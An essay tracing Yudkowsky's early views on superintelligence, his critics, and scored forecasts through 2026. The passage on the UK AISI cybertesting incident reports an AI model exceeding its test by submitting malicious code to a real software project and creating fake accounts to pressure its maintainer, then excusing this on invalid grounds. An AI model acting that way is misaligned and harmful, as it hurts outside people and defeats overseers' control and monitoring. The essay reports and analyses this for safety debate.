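On 2 December 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that some questions could wait until after the Singularity, including whether it was a good thing and whether the "Powers" would be ethical. For now, he wrote, it was enough to answer "Almost certainly" to the first and "of course" to the second. He said people should create greater-than-human minds as soon as possible and let them handle everything else.

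A member posting as Twirlip of Greymist asked Yudkowsky how he could be sure that his model applied to such minds. Yudkowsky began his reply by noting that most goals serve other goals, as when people cross a room to get a tissue because they want to stop an itch. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would question each of its goals until it found one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He expected this goal to be the same for every mind. Yudkowsky thought a Power that found this goal would be ethical as long as it could override any goals people had built in, so he opposed building in anything like Asimov's laws. He believed the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether "we get ground up for spare atoms".

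In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky restated this as a calculation of expected value. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning, in which case building a superintelligence is worth 100. Otherwise every outcome is worth zero:

- build it: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- don't build it: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

Building is the better choice however small the chance that life has meaning, so Yudkowsky felt entitled to ignore the possibility that it has none. But the value of 100 assumes that a mind that discovers what is right will also do it, and the value of zero assumes that what people want doesn't matter if life has no objective meaning.

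He also had a practical reason to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted an open-source project and a whole industry to build an AI before somebody destroyed the world with nanotechnology. He defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. An AI that killed everyone but kept running wouldn't meet that definition, though he counted billions of deaths as probably "at least a partial failure".

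In a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky called his altruistic argument a "supplement" to this practical one. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and asked whether people could see "why I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". Den Otter disagreed because he thought any Power he didn't control was an unacceptable threat, and he proposed going to Mars.

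### The objections he heard

Yudkowsky was already telling his critics in 1996 that they had never faced anything smarter than themselves, so they "cannot possibly appreciate what it is like". He also wrote, "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong."

When a member called him arrogant, Yudkowsky defended that line. He reasoned that 90% of everything is rubbish, so any idea, including his own, starts with a 10% chance of being right. Since one flaw is also enough to break an argument, he could be confident that an argument failed without being confident in his own. This reasoning is sound, but a failed argument can still have a true conclusion. His critics' case only required that a Power might be unethical, and he admitted in the same message that he couldn't disprove that. He traced the fear that Powers would regard us as insignificant to an evolved fear of being replaced. Later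 that month, Hara Ra remarked that the discussion "becomes theology" if one replaces "Powers" with "God".

Bostrom made a more careful objection in December 1998. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He thought a superintelligence might recognise good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on its motives. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and take as many precautions as they had time for.

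Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer", and gave a good reason to be wary of it. Programmers might specify the wrong values. An AI told to preserve human life, with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. This shows that good values are hard to build in, but not that a machine without them would find the right ones. Yudkowsky wrote that he could only "hope and pray" that it would.

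Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, disputed the zero in the calculation. He argued that his own goals were real even if they had value only to him. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, he would be right to object by his own standards, even though the AI might be right to approve by its own. He therefore had good reason not to support the project. In the example above, suppose that the AI kills him whenever life has no objective meaning, and that he values being killed at −100. Building the AI is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80 to him.

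Yudkowsky replied within seven hours that he was "not going to go over this again", mostly because Fabulich had criticised an outdated section of his design. The new version no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume that one option was the most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" after "most correct" if he liked. But if an option is the most correct only to the AI, Fabulich still has a reason to oppose it.

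By September 2000 the Extropians were discussing why an AI would want to be friendly. A member called Zero Powers imagined that a superior mind would resent being asked to solve our "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers would feel that way because he was an evolved human. Yudkowsky was right that a machine needn't feel contempt, but it could still do great harm through indifference.

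In the autumn of 2000, after hearing Yudkowsky speak about Friendly AI, Minsky suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop us from interfering. Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Minsky was "still at the subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal stage" and that he had "written him off unless something new pops up". Yudkowsky may have believed that his own design dealt with the problem, but he didn't explain how. Four years later he was warning people about an AI that would turn the solar system into paperclips, which is much the same worry.

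### From a fallback to a full stop

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, traces the change to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless, and would therefore have a motive to oppose his project. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism shouldn't have cause to regret it. He began working out how to write a backup morality into an AI.

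A message that Fabulich quoted in February 2000 already contained a simple version of this idea. Yudkowsky had described a new goal system in which programmers would give the AI the statement "The humans want you to do X". The AI would act on it if all else was equal and could ignore it otherwise. If life is meaningless, all else is equal, so the AI would do what humans wanted. This would still not protect people from an AI that thought it had found a better reason to do something else.

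By September 2000, Leitl (2000) had noticed that Yudkowsky didn't want to use evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection, and guessed that he thought the result was unlikely to be friendly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from June 2001, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". He now treated this as a problem for designers to solve beforehand.

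In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled thinking of Friendly AI as a contingency plan. Having this plan made his old view easier to give up, because he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without concluding that the world was doomed. But these small admissions also let him repair his strategy each time instead of rethinking it, and he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

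In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a paper on how human intelligence works. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his plans for AI stayed too close to the human design. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to build. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he gave up that view because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, which involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He could now compare this invented device with human intelligence and natural selection. All three steer events into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called any such process an optimization process.

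Natural selection can produce a wasp that eats caterpillars alive because its power to design things is unrelated to kindness. Yudkowsky realised that an AI could likewise steer the world towards any outcome, depending on the goal its designers gave it. He concluded that his old design would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Presumably a machine only preparing for an unknown purpose always has a reason to gather resources and never one to use them.

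In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided to stop and admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI, although he expected to lose status among AI researchers by saying so. He also refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him.

He later gave up the 2001 document too. In June 2006, during his exchange with Hibbard, he wrote that he could recall no positive proposal in it that still seemed correct, which left its warnings about what not to build. He had reversed himself twice, first on whether safety needed special work and then on whether he knew how to do it.

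### Checking his memory

Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of these posts as evidence. He wrote that he couldn't stand reading his old work, that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier, and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. That date is also a little too early, unless the commenter had seen a draft.

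Yudkowsky's 2008 account of his old argument closely matches the messages of December 1996, including the idea that a meaningless universe would give nobody grounds for complaint. But he described his younger self as more confident than the messages show. By December 1999 he was writing that nobody really knew what would come after AI, though it was "probably better" than carrying on with humans. The 2008 posts also present his theory of morality as the foundation of his plans, whereas in March 1999 he had said that it only supplemented the argument from urgency.

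His accounts of why he dropped the open-source plan also differ. In 2008 he presented dropping it as the one real change he made after accepting that AI could be dangerous. In a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources to build one, but he didn't mention safety. When he last modified the page, in April 2001, he still described the open-source strategy as "a valid fallback plan".

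Yudkowsky also wrote the posts to persuade other AI researchers to stop before they made the mistake he had made, and an account with a clear turning point serves that purpose better than a muddled one. The turning point may still be real, but the only evidence for the role of the science fiction story is his own recollection six years later.

### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky's critics may have persuaded him slowly. The thought he dated to 2000 is nearly the same as the objection Fabulich had sent him in March 1999, including the conclusion that people would have reason not to support his project. *That Tiny Note of Discord* doesn't mention Fabulich. People often reject an argument, forget who made it, and later think of it themselves. Something similar happened with Gilliam's question in 2002, except that Yudkowsky remembered who had asked it and credited him.

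Yudkowsky had already admitted the error publicly on SL4 in December 2004, where he gave a different account of his critics. He thought he would have been just as wrong if the Extropians had never "bugged" him. He put more blame on his parents and others who had told him as a child that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He believed this was false of humans, and that arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about machines. In 2008 he added that he had been "skilled in refutation", and would have found the gap in his own position if he had examined it as severely as he did objections.

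Yudkowsky mainly attributes the reversal to his technical work, which fits the final break in 2002. But he had been doing technical work for years without noticing the problem. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". A few hours later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared his design with one that Bostrom might have built around a fixed goal of maximising joy. He had just realised that goals are only a way of storing decisions so that an AI needn't work them out repeatedly. An AI that rebuilt its goal system might therefore discard Bostrom's fixed goal as a leftover, while his own AI could reconstruct its goals from the reasons behind them.

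Yudkowsky admitted that he had been "flat wrong" about goal systems, yet concluded that his old design "would have made it with all major precautions and imperatives intact". The new insight had changed his engineering but not his belief in safety. The important change after 2000 seems to have been that he was trying to specify a morality, so he could no longer leave it for the machine to discover.

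Taking responsibility for a real project could also have raised his standard of proof. His concern for Atkins supports this. But the rule about human wishes dates from February 2000, five months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute, so the institute can't have started the change. It also didn't slow him down at first, since by his own account he wanted to begin coding in 2001. He adopted a much stricter standard only after deciding that his old design would have been fatal. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described this standard as a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI has that property when it starts running, assuming the chips work properly. The dates therefore suggest that technical work caused the break in 2002, and that the critics were a likely source of the earlier doubt.

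### Explaining critics after 2002

Yudkowsky became more willing to call his own ideas provisional. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed a new account of what a Friendly AI should do. He joked that the account would stay current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and added in an update that the insight had taken two days.

Yudkowsky continued to diagnose other people, though. In the December 2004 message, he responded to Justin Corwin's essay on the economic value of AI. He made the substantial criticism that Corwin had left out self-improvement and so assumed a long, profitable period before any takeoff. He also told Corwin, "It sounds like you already know why your essay is indefensible", and suggested that academics have a limited supply of daring, though his criticism did not depend on either remark.

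In 2008, Yudkowsky used his own past to explain others' views. Some AI researchers argued that if they delayed to work on safety, less careful rivals would finish first. He acknowledged that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking", but thought it likely that the possibility of making a fatal mistake themselves didn't feel real to these researchers. He had better grounds for this than for his 1996 diagnoses, because he had once argued the same way.

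It didn't fit everyone who used the argument. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He wanted to make that first AI as safe as possible, because he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky responded to the argument on its merits. He said that safety isn't a module that can be added to an AI, because the whole system's purpose has to be doing the right thing.

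Another commenter asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and said he still wrote like "someone who's never once before admitted a failure". Further down, Yudkowsky told Phil Goetz and Tim Tyler to stop making up opinions for him: "If I haven't posted them explicitly, you lack the power to deduce them." Goetz answered that Yudkowsky had treated Loosemore the same way, and asked him which opinion they had got wrong.

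## Early predictions against the record

In 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that his first design for an AI would have killed everyone. Nobody can test that conclusion because the AI was never built. But he and others in these forums also predicted when new technologies would arrive and what path AI would take, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to judge many of those predictions. People who told critics that they lacked imagination implied that they could see further themselves, and we can use the predictions to test whether they did.

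### Dates that have passed

In 1995 the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would be able to live indefinitely and when there would be self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Neither has happened 31 years later. Forecasts like these are useful because anyone can tell whether what they predict has happened.

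Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Vinge and Kurzweil could still turn out to be right. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was to reach superhuman AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, and it missed both dates.

Other claims had no date. In August 1999 Leitl told a newcomer to the Extropians list that travelling into the Singularity meant "crossing a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky replied on 30 August that this was untrue. He said the Singularity would take only a worldwide computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI, and a laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, left connected to the internet with "what humans call 'security'". After that, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", though he added, "Or at least that's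 the idea."

This prediction can't be proven wrong until somebody builds a working seed AI. But it does suggest that the world should look much as it did in 1999 until then. Instead, people have watched AI systems improve for years and have had plenty of time to panic. Yudkowsky could answer that none of these systems is a seed AI in his sense.

### A review of Yudkowsky's record

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the fullest case against Yudkowsky as a forecaster. Yudkowsky had just published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned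 AI this century at a few per cent.

He thought two of Yudkowsky's predictions had clearly failed. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001, he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute was also designing a programming language, Flare, to build it with. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

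Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he later disowned everything he had written before 2003. Garfinkel still counted it because it closely resembled the later prediction about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky expected that a new technology would soon kill everyone by default. Garfinkel also pointed out that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he explained why he had been slow to see the danger of AI but not why his dates had been wrong.

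Garfinkel's other examples were less settled. One was Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that a small team with little computing power would build "a brain in a box in a basement" that would rapidly become far more capable. Garfinkel objected to the idea that its output might then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky clarified that growth would be that fast only after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments by the early 2010s were too incomplete to justify the 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time.

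Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and guessed that there was a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. He later explained that he had read the old mailing lists a few years earlier and used the examples that came to mind first. He had planned to present them as the main belief guiding each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he couldn't defend that. He also conceded that he had done little to support his conclusion about deference. A list like his can show that someone made serious mistakes but not how often, since even a forecaster who is right 90 times out of 100 makes ten mistakes that a critic could list.

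Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the year before, objected to the method in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since people who never make a large claim have no failures to list. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought outsiders should mainly use him to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that he had done better than almost anyone at identifying them. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be too attached to it.

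They also disagreed about whether the exact probability matters. One commenter noted that if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic from ending humanity matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in one case in two, making the work worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then listen to him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research plan and everyone else is 10% sure. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The plan then looks twice as promising as it would without him, a noticeable difference but far smaller than the one in the pandemic example.

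So both men accepted that Yudkowsky had noticed an important problem early and had been too sure of his answers. In the old forums, claims of superior insight usually covered both the problem and the answers, and his record supports such a claim much better for the problem than for the answers.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn tried to reduce cherry-picking by judging Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single document, the book of their debate. 1a3orn looked for disagreements on which strong evidence had since come in, and asked for each whether events would have been more surprising to a reader who had believed Hanson or to one who had believed Yudkowsky.

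| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts typed in by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Which will come first, AI or brains copied into computers? | AI | Copied brains, by a little | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems find it easy to share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
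| Will an improvement to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | No, mainly on algorithms | Yes | Hanson |
| Does an AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much of it | Yes | Unclear |
| Will AI come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, largely because of the evidence on computing power. During the debate, Yudkowsky gave a "rough estimate" that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. According to 1a3orn, the computing power researchers used to train AI doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase, and improvements in AI nearly always required the additional computing power.

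Commenters disputed several of 1a3orn's verdicts. One argued that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented today's methods if they had been given modern chips, but that they would have got a long way on their own hardware with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. If that is right, ideas mattered more than 1a3orn allowed. But small models remain much weaker than large ones, as 1a3orn replied when a commenter pointed out that language models can run on laptops.

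One commenter thought Yudkowsky had plainly won the argument about sharing, because developers mostly retrain each system and throw the old one away. Others cited experiments that merged two networks by averaging their weights, though this tends to work only if the networks shared the early part of their training.

The scoring may also have favored Hanson. He gets credit for believing that accumulated knowledge mattered more than clever design, but he admired Cyc, whose staff entered the knowledge by hand. He expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models, which learn mostly from ordinary writing, have refuted that prediction. They have also made it hard to defend his remark that getting human-level intelligence from raw data was "pure fantasy". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds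 that Hanson's position probably matters less now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

Yudkowsky has said that he did better than Hanson. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go better than any human without training on human games. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. A later program for the video game StarCraft II, which is more like the real world than Go, needed human games to get started.

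Yudkowsky also remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", meaning that one general mechanism can cover many fields. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the remark, though Yudkowsky had made similar claims there. He may have said it elsewhere. Still, people who score themselves from memory are likely to remember a clearer prediction than the one they made.

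Seven questions are a small sample, and honest readers still disagree about several of them. One reviewer wrote that if people seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". 1a3orn advised ignoring anyone who boasts of a great record without naming specific predictions.

### Who underestimated AI

More recent forecasts are easier to score because the forecasters gave numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies expected a little too much progress.

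| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
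| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. The last forecast in the table, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, looks about 28 years too late. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Few people foresaw the progress in mathematics, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", which is what Hanson had called learning from raw data in 2008.

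These results give some support to the old charge of insufficient imagination. Most of the careful people who predicted how fast AI would improve guessed too low, and some dismissed the correct answer as absurd. That is a reason to suspect that people who express similar doubts now are also guessing too low.

But Todd attributes his own mistakes more to how he extended trends than to a lack of imagination. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. On such tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every few months. After four doublings it is 32%, but a forecaster who expects another two points each time will predict 10%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end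 of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Kurzweil also made his forecasts by extending curves.

People with plenty of imagination made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon. Yudkowsky predicted both nanotechnology and superhuman AI by about 2010. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years, also overestimated the pace of progress, though by far less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning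 at a yearly rate of about $65 billion.

In the old forums, Yudkowsky accused Atkins of failed imagination for doubting that an AI would go from human level to far beyond it almost at once. That is a different question from how quickly test scores will rise. A person can badly underestimate next year's scores and still be right that no such jump will follow.

### How takeoff looks so far

The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Hanson's many competing firms than Yudkowsky's single runaway project. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide from the European think tank CFG, describes major technology firms investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies that compete for the same customers. The public has used their products for years, and none of the firms has taken over the world.

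Yudkowsky's model depended most on feedback, in which AI improves AI, and that has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed ways for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

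The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explained how Anthropic measured AI's involvement in its internal research. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but fully autonomous in none of it.

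A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is extremely fast, but a share of the work isn't the same as a speed. Suppose AI did its share of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace:

- AI does 26%: the project goes about 1.35 times as fast
- AI does 90%: 10 times as fast
- AI does 99%: 100 times as fast

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. This supports Yudkowsky's case, because progress could look gradual for years and then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few tasks. It also supports Hanson's, because those tasks may depend on chips, electricity and long experiments, and a project that can't automate the last 10% of its work never goes more than ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, and the chance that a firm would reorganise its research around what AI does well.

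The faster progress that Todd describes also isn't evidence that this feedback is already powerful, because the speedup began in 2024 and AI was still leading almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026.

The central part of Yudkowsky's model, the explosion that follows a critical point, remains untested. Nobody has yet seen an AI do all of its own research, so nobody knows whether progress would then race ahead for weeks, settle at a faster but steady pace, or stall. It is also unknown whether the first firm with such an AI would keep its lead. Firms have shared or copied many ideas so far, but a firm whose AI made discoveries every day might have less reason to share them, and its rivals might have less time to copy them.

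Hanson's model is untested as well. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect yet on economic output or employment, let alone made the economy double every month. No AIs own property on a large scale, so nobody has tested Hanson's argument that they would respect human property.

The signs Vinge listed in 1998 also have a mixed record. One positive sign was unpredictable systems that seem more like animals than machines, a fair description of modern AI, which engineers train instead of designing piece by piece. The other, lasting unemployment caused by technology, hasn't appeared.

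*AI 2027* described a testable scenario in which AI advances from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat. A takeoff lasting a year or two would be much slower than Yudkowsky's week-long one but much faster than most of his critics expected.

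### Knowing what people value

Systems that can discuss right and wrong in ordinary language have since provided evidence about the early safety arguments. In Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person asks a magical device to get his mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out with an explosion. The wish left out nearly everything the person cared about. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made this problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI once thought. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, doesn't suggest an explosion when someone asks how to rescue a person from a fire.

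Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But that understanding is of no use to people if the machine lies or withholds it. MIRI had also wanted an explicit way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which programmers could use as a goal. Its researchers had often written that this would be hard to get. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought people would soon be able to ask a language model for such judgements and get answers about as accurate as an ordinary person's.

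He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late to use the skill for safety. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Machines now understand English sentences very well but do not control Earth's destiny. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such language skills so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI.

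The main reply was that understanding values had never been the hard part. Soares remembered people saying all along that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". The archives support him, since Yudkowsky made much the same distinction when he argued with Hibbard about smileys in 2006.

That exchange also supports Barnett. Yudkowsky used the two datasets to argue that trainers would struggle to convey the category they had in mind. Language models pick up the intended category surprisingly often, as Hibbard had hoped a learning machine would. Still, recognizing the category as accurately as an ordinary person does may not be enough. A small error in a goal does little damage when a weak system pursues it, but a much more powerful system could find the rare case where the error matters most.

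In July 2026 an incident in Britain gave the dispute a practical example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

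Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

This supports the main point of the reply to Barnett. A system can correctly judge that an action is wrong and take it anyway, so getting good judgements from an AI doesn't by itself make it safe. It also counts against a simpler version of his view that Barnett offered a year later, that language models usually do what their users mean. The testers didn't intend what the model did. It hadn't misread its instructions, but it pursued the task far past the point where anyone wanted it to, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Soares once used as an example.

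This doesn't show that the model knew it was doing harm and didn't care. Järviniemi and colleagues report that during the attacks it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The answer it gave to a direct question may not have guided it while it worked. It was trying to finish the task it had been given, not pursuing a strange goal of its own. Barnett's narrower claim also still holds, because people could get a sound judgement from the model by asking. They could use such judgements to check an AI's actions before it takes them, though the researchers warn that a model which invents excuses is harder to monitor.

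### Being right and being correctable

Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would become one of the most important technologies in the world, at a time when few people took the idea seriously. That doesn't show that he or his forums treated critics well, because a group can defend a true belief badly.

Suppose the members of one forum ignore all their critics, and 60% of their beliefs happen to be true. Members of a second forum start with equally accurate beliefs but listen to their critics. They correct half of their false beliefs and are wrongly talked out of one true belief in ten, so they end up right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why one correct prediction is such weak evidence that a forum was right to ignore its critics. Either forum could easily be right about any single question, and on some questions only the first will be.

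Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. In 2002, Yudkowsky told SL4 that Kurzweil's worldview prevented him from understanding the Singularity. Yudkowsky was still dismissing Kurzweil and Moravec's reasoning in 2008, and 1a3orn judged that he had been quite wrong about computing power. Even if Yudkowsky's diagnosis of Kurzweil was accurate, it did not help SL4 members notice that Kurzweil was right to care so much about hardware.

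The same problem came up when Barnett published his argument in 2023. One LessWrong reviewer later wrote that much of the early response was defensive and attacked claims Barnett hadn't made. Yudkowsky had added a note to his old story about wishes denying that it was a parable about AI, and the reviewer found this denial implausible. Another reader blamed Barnett's confrontational tone for the lack of progress, and Barnett later admitted that his wording had been careless. If MIRI's researchers were right that making an AI care is the hard part, they could have said so and also said plainly what had surprised them, as Bensinger did.

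One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought that from about 2004 to 2014 hardly anyone had been more worth listening to about AI risk than Yudkowsky. The same commenter found him overconfident throughout, and thought he didn't seem to listen to other people or understand their positions well. The commenter advised listening to his criticisms of other views but not deferring to them.

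## How outsiders assessed these communities

Most of the people who scored Yudkowsky's forecasts already thought AI risk was worth studying. Other critics doubted that, or doubted the people studying it, and judged the forums by how members argued as well as by what they believed. Few of these critics were complete outsiders. Ben Goertzel worked with the Singularity Institute for years, and Holden Karnofsky talked at length with its supporters before he reviewed it. They had better evidence than a stranger would, but also more reason to be tactful or resentful.

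### Certainty and cults

*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) compared the Extropians' outlook to a religion. Goertzel thought it gave them a simple, optimistic view of the world and relief from life's ambiguities. He also saw in it a "dismissive, dangerous attitude" towards people who weren't up to the next step in evolution. His main evidence was a 1993 interview in which the roboticist Hans Moravec called the social effects of robots "largely irrelevant", because robots would leave people behind like a spent rocket stage. Goertzel admitted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and that Max More imagined far kinder superhumans.

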